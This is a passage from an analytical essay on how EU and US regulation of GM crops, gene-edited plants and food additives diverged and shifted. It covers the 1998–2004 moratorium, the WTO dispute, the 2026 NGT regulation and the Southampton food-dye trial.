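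But governments could prevent an approval without rejecting the product. Young explains that a proposal went first to a committee of national officials and then, if they could not agree, to ministers. If the ministers reached no qualified majority for or against it, the decision returned to the Commission, which was supposed to adopt its own proposal. The Commission had done something similar in December 1996, when it approved a Swiss company's Bt maize despite objections from several governments.

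After 1998 the Commission stopped using this power. It put new applications on hold when laboratory tests suggested that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. A Commission spokesman told The Independent in June 1999 that there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". The moratorium therefore depended on a minority of governments and on a Commission unwilling to overrule them.

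Relaxing the underlying law is harder. The Commission needs the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so a minority of governments can block the change.

The same voting rules could also have blocked stricter laws, but Bernauer explains that national bans put pressure on governments to accept them. If Austria bans a maize variety and Spain allows it, a food company that sells in both countries must keep two supplies apart or stop using the variety. Each further national ban makes the single market work less well. Governments that favoured GM crops could not get the others to relax their rules, because strict rules had strong public support in around half of the member states. They decided that strict common rules would be better for them than a fragmented market and gradually accepted them, a process Bernauer calls "ratcheting up".

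European food processors and retailers, the firms most exposed to consumer campaigns, also came to support stricter regulation, which left biotechnology companies with few allies in business. In the United States, by contrast, farmers, processors and seed companies stayed largely united, and individual states had little power to set their own rules.

### The 2003 laws

The EU replaced its 1990 directive in 2001 and added two regulations in 2003. Under this system, which still applies, a company submits its evidence to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Commission drafts a decision based on EFSA's assessment, and the member governments vote on it. An authorisation lasts ten years. Businesses must keep records that trace GM ingredients through the supply chain, and they must label GM food even when refining removes all the modified DNA, as in some oils. The Commission proposed these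 labelling rules in July 2001, with a 1% tolerance for accidental traces, according to European Sources Online's *GMOs* (2002). The final law set the tolerance at 0.9%.

Food companies preferred reformulating their products to labelling them as GM, and by 2003, according to Bernauer, the number of labelled GM foods on sale had approached zero. But meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label, so livestock farmers could go on buying GM soy without shoppers noticing.

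David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumers, tried to restart approvals before the new laws were complete. Germany, France, Greece, Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria refused, according to Just Food's *Byrne GM move blocked by EU member states*. The Commission resumed approvals in May 2004, just after the new rules came into force. By then, the moratorium's supporters had obtained the permanent restrictions they had asked for in 1999.

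### The WTO case

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO. The moratorium did not stop imports of varieties that the EU had already approved, but American farmers kept adopting new ones, which were hard to keep out of exports. Between 1995 and 1999 the American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% to 12%, which cost exporters about $200 million a year. Soybean exports fell too, although the US Department of Agriculture attributed most of the 1997–98 decline to cheaper Argentine beans, many of them also GM.

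American farm groups and their supporters in Congress wanted to challenge the whole European system. In its complaint of May 2003 (DS291), however, the United States accepted that the EU could require approval before sale, and asked only that the EU stop delaying its own procedures and remove the national bans. Young, who interviewed officials on both sides, found that the Bush administration did not want a broad ruling that might later bind American regulators. The administration also wanted a case it was confident of winning, and seems to have hoped to limit the damage to relations with Europe around the time of the Iraq war.

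The panel reported in September 2006. According to the US trade representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, although the EU denied that one had existed. The panel ruled that the moratorium broke the SPS Agreement by causing "undue delays", which it found for 24 of the 27 products the complainants had listed. It also ruled against the national bans because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

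The WTO panel did not condemn the European system itself, and it rejected the claim that the moratorium needed its own risk assessment. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim report, points out that the panel also did not examine whether GM products were safe or whether the EU had a right to require approval in advance. The EU could therefore comply by making decisions faster, whereas in the hormone case it could have complied fully only by dropping a popular ban or finding better evidence for it.

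The EU's deadline passed in January 2008. The United States asked for permission to retaliate, then agreed a month later to suspend the request, and it has never imposed sanctions. Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010.

The Commission approved 23 GM varieties for food and feed between 2004 and March 2010, although none of them won a qualified majority. In 17 committee votes from 2007 to 2009, supporters had between 141 and 214 of the 345 votes, when they needed 255. The Commission approved the varieties by using a power it had not used during the moratorium.

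The WTO case probably sped up a change that the Commission wanted anyway. Young attributes the change mainly to the Commission, which had long been friendlier to GM crops than most governments. He found little sign that European exporters feared sanctions or that governments had changed their minds. But approvals rose from one a year in 2005 and 2006 to six in 2007, just after the ruling, and the Commission's trade department used the ruling to press for speed. Feed companies and livestock farmers were also running short of soy and maize they could legally import.

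Pollack and Shaffer (2010), in *An Initial Response*, add that the Commission was selective about what it pushed for. It approved the imports that North American farmers cared about and tacitly accepted that most governments would not let anyone grow GM crops. American pressure also eased because China was buying far more soybeans, which made Europe a less important customer.

### National bans and the 2015 opt-out

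In June 2005 the Commission asked ministers to lift eight national bans, and they voted down all eight proposals. This was the first time a qualified majority had formed against the Commission on GMOs, according to the European Commission's *GMOs* (2005). In the closest vote, 234 votes went against the Commission, two more than the 232 needed to defeat it.

The Commission had one success, which shows how much the voting rule mattered. In October 2007, 15 governments opposed its plan to make Austria allow sales of two GM maize varieties, and only four supported it. But eight abstained, so the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. The Commission went ahead, and Austria had to lift its ban on sales, though its ban on growing the maize stayed in place.

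Bans on growing GM crops then spread. Most concerned MON810, a Monsanto Bt maize that resists a pest called the corn borer. Hungary banned the crop in 2005, France in 2008, and Germany and Luxembourg in 2009. In March 2010 the Commission approved a GM potato for industrial starch, the first crop it had cleared for cultivation since 1998. At the same time, it announced that it would let each member state decide which GM crops its farmers could grow.

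Even this proposal took five years to adopt. Britain, France, Germany and Belgium were still holding it up in June 2012, according to Greens/EFA's *Letter to Commissioner Dalli*. The directive, adopted in March 2015, lets a government ask a company to leave its territory out of an application. If the company refuses, the government may ban the crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, as long as these do not contradict EFSA's safety assessment. Seventeen member states, and regions in two others, opted out within months.

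The earlier bans were legally weak because governments justified them by claiming a risk they had not shown. Under the 2015 law, governments no longer have to claim a risk. Foreign farmers have little reason to object, since a ban on growing GM maize in Hungary does not stop them from selling it there. In 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM imports, but the European Parliament rejected it.

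MON810 maize is now the only GM crop that the EU allows farmers to grow, and Spain has about 95% of the area, according to *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. *Union européenne* (Noisette, 2020) notes that only Spain and Portugal have grown it since 2017. The French campaign group Inf'OGM counted 136,338 hectares in four countries in 2016 and 100,927 hectares in 2021, or 0.7% of the EU's maize. *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España* (Ministerio de Agricultura, Pesca y Alimentación, 2024) estimates from seed sales that the region of Aragon had 32,972 hectares in 2024.

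GM varieties cover about 93% of the US maize area and 96% of the US soybean area, according to Allmark (2025), a thesis at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences. The US soybean area was 34.8 million hectares in 2026, according to a European Commission market note. If 96% of that is GM, US GM soy alone covers about 33 million hectares, more than 300 times the EU's GM maize area in 2021. The EU relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants in 2026, but crops such as MON810, which carry genes from other species, still fall under the older laws.

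### Imported feed

The EU imported 20.6 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2024/25, the most in a decade, and the US Department of Agriculture expected it to import 19.5 million tonnes in 2025/26, according to eFeedLink's *EU to receive nearly 20 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025/26* (2026). The EU also imports about 14 million tonnes of whole soybeans a year, while European farmers harvest about 3 million, according to Safras e Mercado's *EU Soybean Imports Seen at 13.7M Tons in 2026/27*. Most of this soy is fed to livestock. Some suppliers sell certified non-GM soy, but Brazil, Argentina and the United States grow mainly GM varieties.

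American farmers harvest about 3.6 tonnes of soybeans per hectare. At that yield, the whole beans Europe imports alone take up about 3.9 million hectares abroad, nearly 40 times the area on which Europeans grow GM maize.

Most of this is not leakage. Europe was buying American soy for its livestock long before GM varieties existed, and would probably import similar amounts today even with no restriction on growing them. European farmers still plant maize on the land where they might have planted Bt maize, so the restriction has probably led to little extra GM planting abroad, though nobody seems to have measured the amount.

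The imports matter more to whether the restriction achieves its purpose. If the aim was to keep GM plants away from European wildlife and neighbouring fields, the restriction has worked almost completely outside Spain and Portugal. It has also largely worked for shoppers who did not want GM ingredients in their own food. But it has done little for anyone who objected to GM farming itself, because European demand helps pay for GM soy in the Americas.

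The EU's restrictions may have had little illness to prevent. In 2000, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on the market, and EFSA has given favourable opinions on the crops that the Commission has approved since.

The feed trade led to another small exemption. Exporting countries often approve a new variety before the EU does, and a few stray grains of it could once make a whole cargo illegal. Since 2011 the EU has allowed animal feed, but not food, to contain up to 0.1% of certain varieties still awaiting approval.

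### Field trials and company research

Research can move more easily than farmland. Europe already had far fewer field trials than the United States in 2003, according to Bernauer, and Allmark describes European trials continuing to decline and research moving abroad. Romania still allows field trials, but the only ones under way involve plum trees, according to Dobrescu's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025).

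Some companies have left openly. BASF, the German company that developed the GM starch potato, announced in January 2012 that it would move its plant science headquarters to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops solely for Europe. Monsanto said in 2013 that it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

These decisions fit the claim that restricted work moves elsewhere, but they are not enough to estimate a leakage rate. The United States had the larger market for GM seed and would have attracted much of the research anyway. Some European projects may also have ended without anyone continuing them abroad. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, so ownership did not move abroad with the laboratories. A European firm can earn money from GM seed in Iowa whatever the rules are in Germany, which may have made those rules easier for the industry to accept.

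### Influence on other countries

Grain is much harder to keep separate than cattle. Farmers, elevators and shippers handle it in bulk, and wind and insects carry pollen between fields. A new GM variety that the EU has not approved can endanger exports by farmers who never planted it. Young found that this risk reduced American demand for new varieties during the moratorium and made other countries reluctant to grow or import them. According to Bernauer, the divide between Europe and the United States contributed substantially to delays in bringing GM wheat and rice to market.

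American seed companies and farmers became wary of launching a variety before their main export markets had approved it, as Pollack and Shaffer describe. This is a de facto Brussels effect, but a limited one, because they waited for the approval and then planted the crop. By approving more imports, the Commission reduced both the conflict with Washington and the EU's influence over what Americans grew.

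Other governments copied the EU only in part. Norway, Switzerland and much of Central and Eastern Europe aligned their rules with the EU's, many of them as future members or close trading partners. Australia, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea made labelling compulsory but generally kept their rules less strict than the EU's. Bernauer thought that American rules might tighten if a large state required labels and its rules began to affect producers elsewhere. A small state, Vermont, prompted federal action when its labelling law took effect in July 2016. Within a month Congress had replaced that law with a milder national disclosure rule, which much of the food industry preferred to a different law in each state.

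During a food crisis in 2002, several southern African governments objected to American food aid that contained GM maize. Zambia refused it altogether, while some of its neighbours accepted the maize once it was milled so that nobody could plant it. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued in its WTO case that the European moratorium had contributed to developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and impede research. The EU answered that it was defending every WTO member's right to assess GMOs carefully before allowing their sale.

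Europe could plausibly have discouraged developing countries from adopting GM crops in two ways. African farmers who export to Europe might lose customers if GM crops mixed with their own, and Bernauer reports that many developing countries refused help with the technology for this reason. European governments were also reluctant to fund crop biotechnology in their aid programmes. If these pressures kept useful seeds from poor farmers, some of the people harmed by Europe's restriction had no say in it.

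But African governments also had their own reasons for caution, including doubts about safety and worries about dependence on foreign seed companies. South Africa has grown GM crops since the late 1990s while continuing to export food to Europe. Fear of losing food exports also does little to explain why most African countries were slow to adopt GM cotton. Burkina Faso adopted it in 2008 but later gave it up because the fibres were too short to fetch a good price. European influence was probably one cause among several, and its importance surely varied between countries. The statements of two parties to a lawsuit are not enough to establish how much it mattered.

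### The cost to European farmers

Early estimates suggested that Europeans were giving up little. A 1999 study that Bernauer cites calculated that if every farmer in the world switched to GM maize and soy, maize would become at most 4.9% cheaper and soybeans 1.7% cheaper. Bernauer also found no good evidence that the average grower had gained substantially between 1996 and 2002. Some farmers seemed to choose GM seed because it made weeds and insects easier to manage.

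Later research was more favourable to the crops. In 2014 the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%. Europe could not expect gains that large, because the benefits were greater in developing countries, where farmers often have fewer other ways to control pests. The benefits were also greater for insect-resistant crops than for those that survive weedkiller. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no evidence in national data that GM crops had sped up the long-term growth of American yields.

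Spain offers more direct evidence because its farmers may choose whether to plant MON810, a genetically modified maize. In 2021 they planted it on 21% of their maize area. The seed costs more and pays for itself mainly where corn borers are common, so most Spanish growers did not use it. Farmers in cooler countries with fewer borers would probably gain less, which may help explain why they have not fought harder against the bans. Some farmers can also earn more by avoiding GM feed, since several large European supermarket chains promote food with "GM-free" labels, according to a US government report in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021).

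However, the Spanish figures measure demand for a single variety from the 1990s. American maize growers can buy newer seed that combines several kinds of insect resistance with tolerance of weedkillers, and nearly all of them plant GM varieties. The figures also leave out crops that companies might have developed for European conditions if they had expected to be able to sell them.

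## Gene-edited plants

In June 2026 the EU decided to exempt many gene-edited plants from the rules that govern older GM crops. Of the EU's well-known restrictions on food and chemicals, the one on gene-edited plants best fits the erosion claim. No court or WTO panel had ordered the change, several competitors had already relaxed their own rules, and EU legislators listed competitiveness among their aims. But the legislators also had scientific reasons, so it is less clear that competition caused the change.

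Gene editing alters an organism's DNA at a chosen place. The most widely used tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. Unlike MON810 maize, most edited plants contain no DNA from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, a 2026 review by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti that favours the reform, reports that 92% of known applications make small changes of the kind that switch a gene off. Similar mutations occur in nature, and standard laboratory tests generally cannot distinguish them from edits.

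### The 2018 ruling

Since the 1950s, plant breeders have used radiation to cause random mutations and kept the few useful plants. The EU's 2001 directive on GMOs exempts this older kind of mutagenesis. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, went to court with eight other associations to argue that newer methods should not share the exemption. They worried most about crops that resist weedkillers. The French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

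The Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed with them on 25 July 2018. According to the Court's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), plants made by any form of mutagenesis are legally GMOs, and the directive exempts only techniques with a long safety record. The Court thought the risks of newer techniques "might prove to be similar" to those of inserting a foreign gene, because they could have the same effects and produce new varieties much faster than before. It held that exempting the newer techniques would go against the precautionary principle.

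The judges were interpreting a law from 2001 and did not find that edited plants were dangerous. After the ruling, two plants with the same mutation could have different legal statuses because one breeder had used radiation and the other CRISPR. The biotechnology industry had argued that the methods differed little, according to Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018). EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, quotes Stefan Jansson, a Swedish scientist, as saying of an edited cabbage he had grown, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." It also quotes critics who called the decision "catastrophic" and "absurd". The French government welcomed the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *French government welcomes European Court of Justice's clarification*.

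### From the ruling to the new law

In November 2019, less than 16 months after the ruling, national governments asked the Commission to study the problem. The Commission reported in April 2021 that GMO law was unsuitable for some edited plants, and it proposed a new law in July 2023.

Parliament settled its position in 2024, but governments remained divided until March 2025. They reached agreement by insisting that each country could still ban growing plants with more complex edits, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *European Union takes giant leap forward toward embracing technologically enhanced agriculture* (2025). Negotiators struck a provisional deal on 4 December 2025, as Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* reported. The governments adopted the text by qualified majority on 21 April 2026, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council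 approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026), and Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026, but its main provisions apply only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission notes that edited plants remain under the GMO rules until then. The Commission plans to adopt the detailed rules on evidence in early 2028, according to its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. The full restriction on edited plants will therefore last almost exactly ten years from the ruling.

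### How a plant qualifies as conventional

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) applies to plants made with these techniques, or NGT plants. Breeders may have edited the plant's own DNA at a chosen place, or inserted DNA that the species could have acquired through breeding. The regulation puts each NGT plant in one of two categories and treats those in category 1 as conventional. A category 1 plant must meet four conditions.

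1. It contains no DNA from outside the breeders' gene pool, which consists of the species itself and others that breeders can cross with it. Developers may insert foreign DNA temporarily while they make the edit, but they must remove all of it.
2. Each change is of a permitted type. An edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or delete any number. Developers may insert a longer sequence only if it already exists in the gene pool. It must also leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
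3. The changes are few enough. A plant may have up to three small edits in each sequence that codes for a protein, and up to 20 changes of all kinds for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so its limit would be 120.
4. The developer did not intend the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance.

The fourth condition concerns how farmers use a crop. Fields of herbicide-tolerant plants can encourage resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and insecticidal plants can harm pollinators. Legislators acknowledged that the weed problem arises whatever the breeding method, so they were holding edited plants to a stricter standard than conventional ones. Parliament had asked for both traits to be excluded from the easier route. These two traits dominate GM farming in the Americas, and their exclusion means a company cannot use that route for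 an edited equivalent of Roundup Ready soy. The loss to breeders is limited, since only 59 of the more than 1,000 gene-editing studies that Regnault-Roger and colleagues count deal with herbicide tolerance.

Before a field trial, a national authority checks whether a plant meets the conditions for category 1, but nobody assesses its safety as such. If the plant has not been checked before the product goes on sale, EFSA has 30 working days to do the check and the Commission has another 30 to issue a decision. Offspring from ordinary breeding keep category 1 status without a new check. Authorisation as a GMO typically takes many years, and the studies often cost tens of millions of euros, according to Regnault-Roger and colleagues.

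All other NGT plants fall into category 2 and stay under GMO law, with some concessions. Developers may submit less safety data if the plant is familiar, and regulators may waive post-market environmental monitoring. Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as MON810, get no concessions.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Older GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMO safety assessment | No | Yes, adapted to the plant | Yes |
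| GMO label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duration of approval | No expiry | Usually unlimited after first renewal | Ten years, renewable |
| National bans on growing | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Seed from category 1 plants must still carry the label "NGT-1", and a public database will list the approved plants. Farmers can therefore tell whether seed is category 1, but food made from these plants, such as bread, will not be labelled.

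### What moved the legislators

Official documents on the new rules repeatedly cite competitiveness. Governments wanted to reduce external dependencies and give European firms a level playing field, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) cites farmers' competitiveness and their dependence on imports. The regulation's stated reasons include competitiveness, "strategic autonomy", food security and crops that need fewer pesticides.

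Other countries had moved first. The US Department of Agriculture announced in March 2018, four months before the Court's ruling, that it would not regulate edited plants that breeders could have developed by traditional methods. By 2026 the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines had approved about ten edited varieties for sale. With so few approved, European farmers had probably lost few sales to edited crops so far, and legislators seem to have acted mainly because they expected competition later.

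Farmers and breeders wanted the change. Jessica Polfjärd, who led Parliament's work on the law, said European farmers had "long been calling for access to these modern breeding tools". Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the vote a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. The seed industry association Euroseeds (2026) had urged Parliament to confirm the deal. A coalition of 30 organisations from across the food chain also welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). These statements show how much the alliances had changed since European food companies turned against GM crops in the late 1990s, though they don't prove that lobbying decided the votes.

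The scientific advice changed less. In 2012, six years before the ruling, EFSA had compared plants carrying genes from their own gene pool with conventional ones, and many plant scientists rejected the ruling as soon as it came out. In 2020 and 2022, EFSA advised that developers of such plants should not always have to supply full GMO safety data. The Commission's 2021 study could also draw on more safety evidence than the Court had considered, which strengthened an existing argument for relaxing the rules.

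The Commission also found the old rules hard to enforce. In 2023 the EU's network of GMO laboratories confirmed that no test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with identical DNA. Inspectors can test beef for hormone residues and soy for a bacterial gene, but for many edited crops they would have to rely on exporters' declarations. European breeders would have obeyed a ban that undeclared imports could evade. Learning more about the technique therefore made the competitive problem look worse.

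There is little sign of trade pressure. The United States had no WTO ruling on gene editing to enforce and no tariffs over it, and the regulation's stated reasons do not include a trade dispute. Foreign developers will still benefit, because the same rules cover imports.

### The case against the law

Five governments recorded objections in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026). Hungary called the law "conceptually flawed" because it sorts plants by the type and number of edits, when any danger would come from a plant's new properties. A single small change can have a large effect, and 20 changes can have none. Supporters can answer that the same is true of natural mutations, which nobody assesses this way. But editing lets a breeder make several chosen changes at once, and speed was one of the Court's reasons for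 caution in 2018.

Austria said that nobody had given a scientific justification for the numerical limits. It also complained about a late change that exempted introns (the stretches within a gene that do not code for protein) and the sequences that regulate genes from the limit of three edits per protein-coding sequence. The governments' mandate had contained no such exception.

Slovakia voted against the law because shoppers will not be able to tell which foods come from category 1 plants. Supporters argue that these plants are equivalent to conventional ones, which addresses concerns about safety. But some people object to the technology for other reasons, and they lose the choice that GMO labels gave them.

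The lack of labels also causes trouble for organic farmers, who may not use category 1 plants. Seed labels will help them choose what to sow, but Austria asked how they could avoid edited ingredients in animal feed without large extra costs. The law protects them from penalties if edited material gets into their products accidentally or unavoidably, but it doesn't cover the cost of keeping supplies separate.

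Patents were the last big obstacle in the negotiations. Parliament voted in 2024 to ban all patents on NGT plants, but the final law allows them. Friends of the Earth Europe warned in a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Bayer, Corteva and BASF could use patents to claim traits that also arise naturally. Patents cannot cover traits or sequences that occur in nature, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). A small breeder might still struggle to prove that a plant arose naturally, because tests may not show it. Developers must disclose the patents they know of, and the Commission will oversee a voluntary licensing code. A year after the first products go on sale, the Commission will study the effects of patents and may then propose binding rules.

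Friends of the Earth also said that nobody could be held accountable if the plants caused harm, which goes too far because general food law and environmental liability rules still apply. The group added that edited crops had "largely disappointed" outside Europe, which, if true, means Europe had little to fear from competitors.

### Erosion or correction

The timing suggests erosion. Most of the scientific argument was available in 2018, while foreign approvals and official concern about competitiveness grew afterwards. However, the restriction came from a court's reading of a law written before CRISPR existed. Legislators had never voted to put edited plants under GMO rules, and governments began to reconsider within 16 months of the ruling.

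Neither explanation accounts well for which plants the EU chose to exempt. EFSA has judged older GM crops favourably too, yet legislators saw no reason to relax the rules for them. Public distrust of foreign genes probably still matters, as does inspectors' ability to detect them. Competition probably explains why the EU acted when it did, and the scientific case helps to explain why it exempted only plants that could have arisen through breeding.

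Europeans lose little protection under the new law if category 1 plants are as safe as conventional ones, because the ruling then protected nobody's health. If Hungary is right about the risks, the EU has given up a real safeguard. That would be the kind of erosion people worry about with AI, in which competition weakens a rule that still serves its purpose.

Negotiating files may already contain some of the evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations. They could show whether the late exception for introns and regulatory sequences came from a scientific assessment or a request by breeders, and why governments changed their minds. France welcomed the 2018 ruling but was not among the five governments that recorded objections in April 2026. If EFSA's opinions persuaded French officials, that would suggest correction, whereas worries about Chinese and American seed would suggest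 erosion.

The EU's treatment of edited animals and microorganisms will also help show whether it changes its rules in response to evidence. The law leaves them out because scientists know less about them. If the EU exempts them only after EFSA has filled the gaps, it is probably acting on the new knowledge, but an earlier exemption in response to foreign sales would be hard to call a scientific correction. The Commission can also change the limits for category 1 plants, and must publish a scientific justification when it does. If it tightened them after unfavourable findings, that would be good evidence that it is following the science. The first official review of the law cannot come before mid-2031, three years after the earliest date on which a plant could qualify.

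## Food additives

While the EU was loosening its rules on gene-edited plants, the United States was moving towards European practice on food additives. Since 2023, US states and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have banned or started to phase out several additives that manufacturers in Europe had largely stopped using. The EU still allows some of these additives, although campaigners often describe the changes as the United States catching up with EU law.

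### How each side approves an additive

EU manufacturers may use only the additives on an official list, which sets out the foods each one can go into and usually the amount. An additive qualifies if it is safe at the proposed level, meets a technical need and does not mislead shoppers. As with GM crops, approval follows an assessment by EFSA. In 2010 the EU told EFSA to re-evaluate more than 300 additives already on the market. EFSA missed the end-of-2020 deadline but reopened many decades-old approvals.

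American law has required the FDA's approval for new food additives since 1958, but it exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). A company may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. According to the economic analysis in the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the agency filed 1,309 voluntary GRAS notices for food and animal feed between 1998 and March 2025. Of the 1,215 it had finished with, it had no questions about 961 and found the evidence insufficient in 23. It stopped evaluating the other 231 at the company's request, which does not by itself prevent the company from selling the ingredient.

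The FDA assumes that companies have declared another 1,000 to 3,000 substances safe without notifying it. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study that relied partly on industry interviews, and the upper figure is an assumption.

In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make GRAS notices compulsory, with comments due by 9 December. Under the proposal, companies could still sell an ingredient while the agency reviewed it, according to the law firm AGG in *Self-GRAS No More?*. Keller & Heckman, another law firm, notes in *FDA announces proposed mandatory GRAS notification rule* (2026) that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has said Congress may need to give the FDA more powers.

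The FDA had no schedule for reviewing old approvals, and this contributed more to the best-known differences with Europe than the GRAS exemption, on which campaigners put much of the blame for unsafe additives. The exemption does not cover colours, so the FDA must approve every dye, and the agency's own rules specifically allowed all four of the additives below.

### Four disputed additives

| Additive | Main use | EU | US federal rules |
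|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | Whitens sweets and icing | Banned in food in 2022 | Allowed up to 1% of a food's weight |
| Brominated vegetable oil | Keeps citrus flavouring mixed into soft drinks | Not on the list | Approval revoked in 2024 |
| Potassium bromate | Strengthens bread dough | Not on the list | FDA asked bakers in 1991 to stop using it |
| Red No. 3 (erythrosine) | Colours sweets and cherries | Allowed only in certain preserved cherries | Approval revoked in 2025, with a 2027 deadline for food |

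The ban on titanium dioxide is the most recent of the European restrictions and the most scientifically disputed. EFSA saw no clear danger in 2016 but asked for more data. In May 2021 it concluded that it could no longer rule out DNA damage and so could not set a safe intake. Reviewers in Britain, Canada and Australia examined much the same evidence and did not think it justified a ban. The EU exempted medicines because many pills contain the pigment and an immediate ban could have caused shortages.

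Britain stopped allowing brominated vegetable oil in 1970 because bromine from the oil builds up in the body. The same year, the FDA withdrew the oil's GRAS status but let drinks makers keep using small amounts while they did more research. The agency revoked this interim permission in 2024, after studies in rats found harm to the thyroid. PepsiCo had already removed the oil from Gatorade in 2013, after a teenager in Mississippi started a petition.

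Potassium bromate caused kidney tumours in rats in Japanese studies published in the 1980s. Thorough baking turns nearly all of it into harmless bromide, but some can remain if a baker uses too much or takes the bread out early. Britain banned it in 1990. The FDA relied on voluntary action instead, partly because it had approved bromate before 1958 and the law makes such approvals harder to withdraw.

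The FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in the 1990s because it caused cancer in rats, but left it in food despite several petitions, according to the Washington Examiner's *FDA*. A law called the Delaney Clause treats a colour that people eat as unsafe if it causes cancer in humans or animals, as the FDA (2026) explained when it revoked approvals for some solvents. The agency thinks the tumours arose through a hormonal process specific to rats, but the clause makes no exception for that. Campaigners cited the clause in a 2022 petition, and the FDA revoked the dye's approval in January 2025. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it, after which American rules on the dye will be stricter than the EU's.

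### Additives that only the US banned

Before Red No. 3, the FDA had banned other additives that the EU now allows. In 1969 it banned cyclamate, an artificial sweetener common in diet drinks, after rats fed large doses of a cyclamate and saccharin mixture developed bladder tumours. In 1985 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that cyclamate does not cause cancer by itself. The US ban nonetheless remains in force, while some European diet sodas still contain cyclamate. The FDA banned the red dye amaranth in 1976, again because of a disputed rat study. The EU allows it in fish roe and some alcoholic drinks.

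Both American bans are older than the EU's ban on hormones in beef, and competition from countries without such bans has not weakened them. Manufacturers had other sweeteners and red dyes, so they had little reason to fight the bans for decades.

The IRGC also lists trans fats among the foods that the US regulated more strictly. In 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of these fats, were not "generally recognized as safe". The EU's limit on trans fats took effect in 2021.

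### The Southampton trial

Researchers had argued for more than 30 years over whether food dyes make children hyperactive. In 2004, psychologists at the University of Southampton found some effect in three-year-olds, and they then ran a larger trial to test the finding. They published the results in the Lancet as *Food additives and hyperactive behaviour* (2007).

The researchers recruited 153 three-year-olds and 144 children aged eight or nine. Families volunteered through local nurseries, playgroups and schools, according to a statement by Britain's Committee on Toxicity, so the sample was not limited to children with behavioural problems. Each child first gave up foods containing the additives, then had three kinds of drink in random order, with breaks between them: a placebo and two mixtures of dyes with the preservative sodium benzoate. Neither the families nor the people rating the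 children knew which drink was which.

Barrett (2007), in *Diet & Nutrition*, reported that mix A contained sunset yellow, carmoisine, tartrazine and Ponceau 4R. Mix B contained sunset yellow, carmoisine, quinoline yellow and allura red. The daily dose of dye was about the amount in two small bags of sweets, or four bags for the older children on mix B.

The main outcome was a hyperactivity score that combined ratings by parents and teachers with classroom observations and, for the older children, a computer test of attention. Among all the three-year-olds, mix A raised the score by 0.20 standard deviations compared with the placebo (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average child on mix A was more hyperactive than about 58% of children on the placebo. Mix B had no significant effect at this age. Among eight- and nine-year-olds who drank at least 85%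 of their drinks and had complete data, mix A raised the score by 0.12 standard deviations and mix B by 0.17.

These effects are small, and mix B oddly affected only the older group. The trial also could not separate the effects of the dyes from each other or from that of the benzoate, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not know which compound was responsible, according to CTV News' *Food additives appear to increase hyperactivity*. However, a blinded trial in ordinary children is fairly good evidence that something in the drinks had an effect.

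A 2012 meta-analysis found that synthetic food dyes had effects about one-sixth to one-third as large as the improvement from ADHD medication, according to *Potential impacts of synthetic food dyes on activity and attention in children*, a 2022 review. The meta-analysis also estimated that dyes may contribute to symptoms in 8% of children with ADHD.

### A warning label in Europe

EFSA reviewed the trial in March 2008 and called it limited evidence of a small effect, too inconsistent to justify changing the safe intakes. The European Parliament still obtained a compulsory warning on foods containing any of the six dyes in the trial, during negotiations on a new additives law. Since July 2010 the label has had to say that the dye "may have an adverse effect on activity and attention in children". Alcoholic drinks are exempt, and the rule does not cover sodium benzoate.

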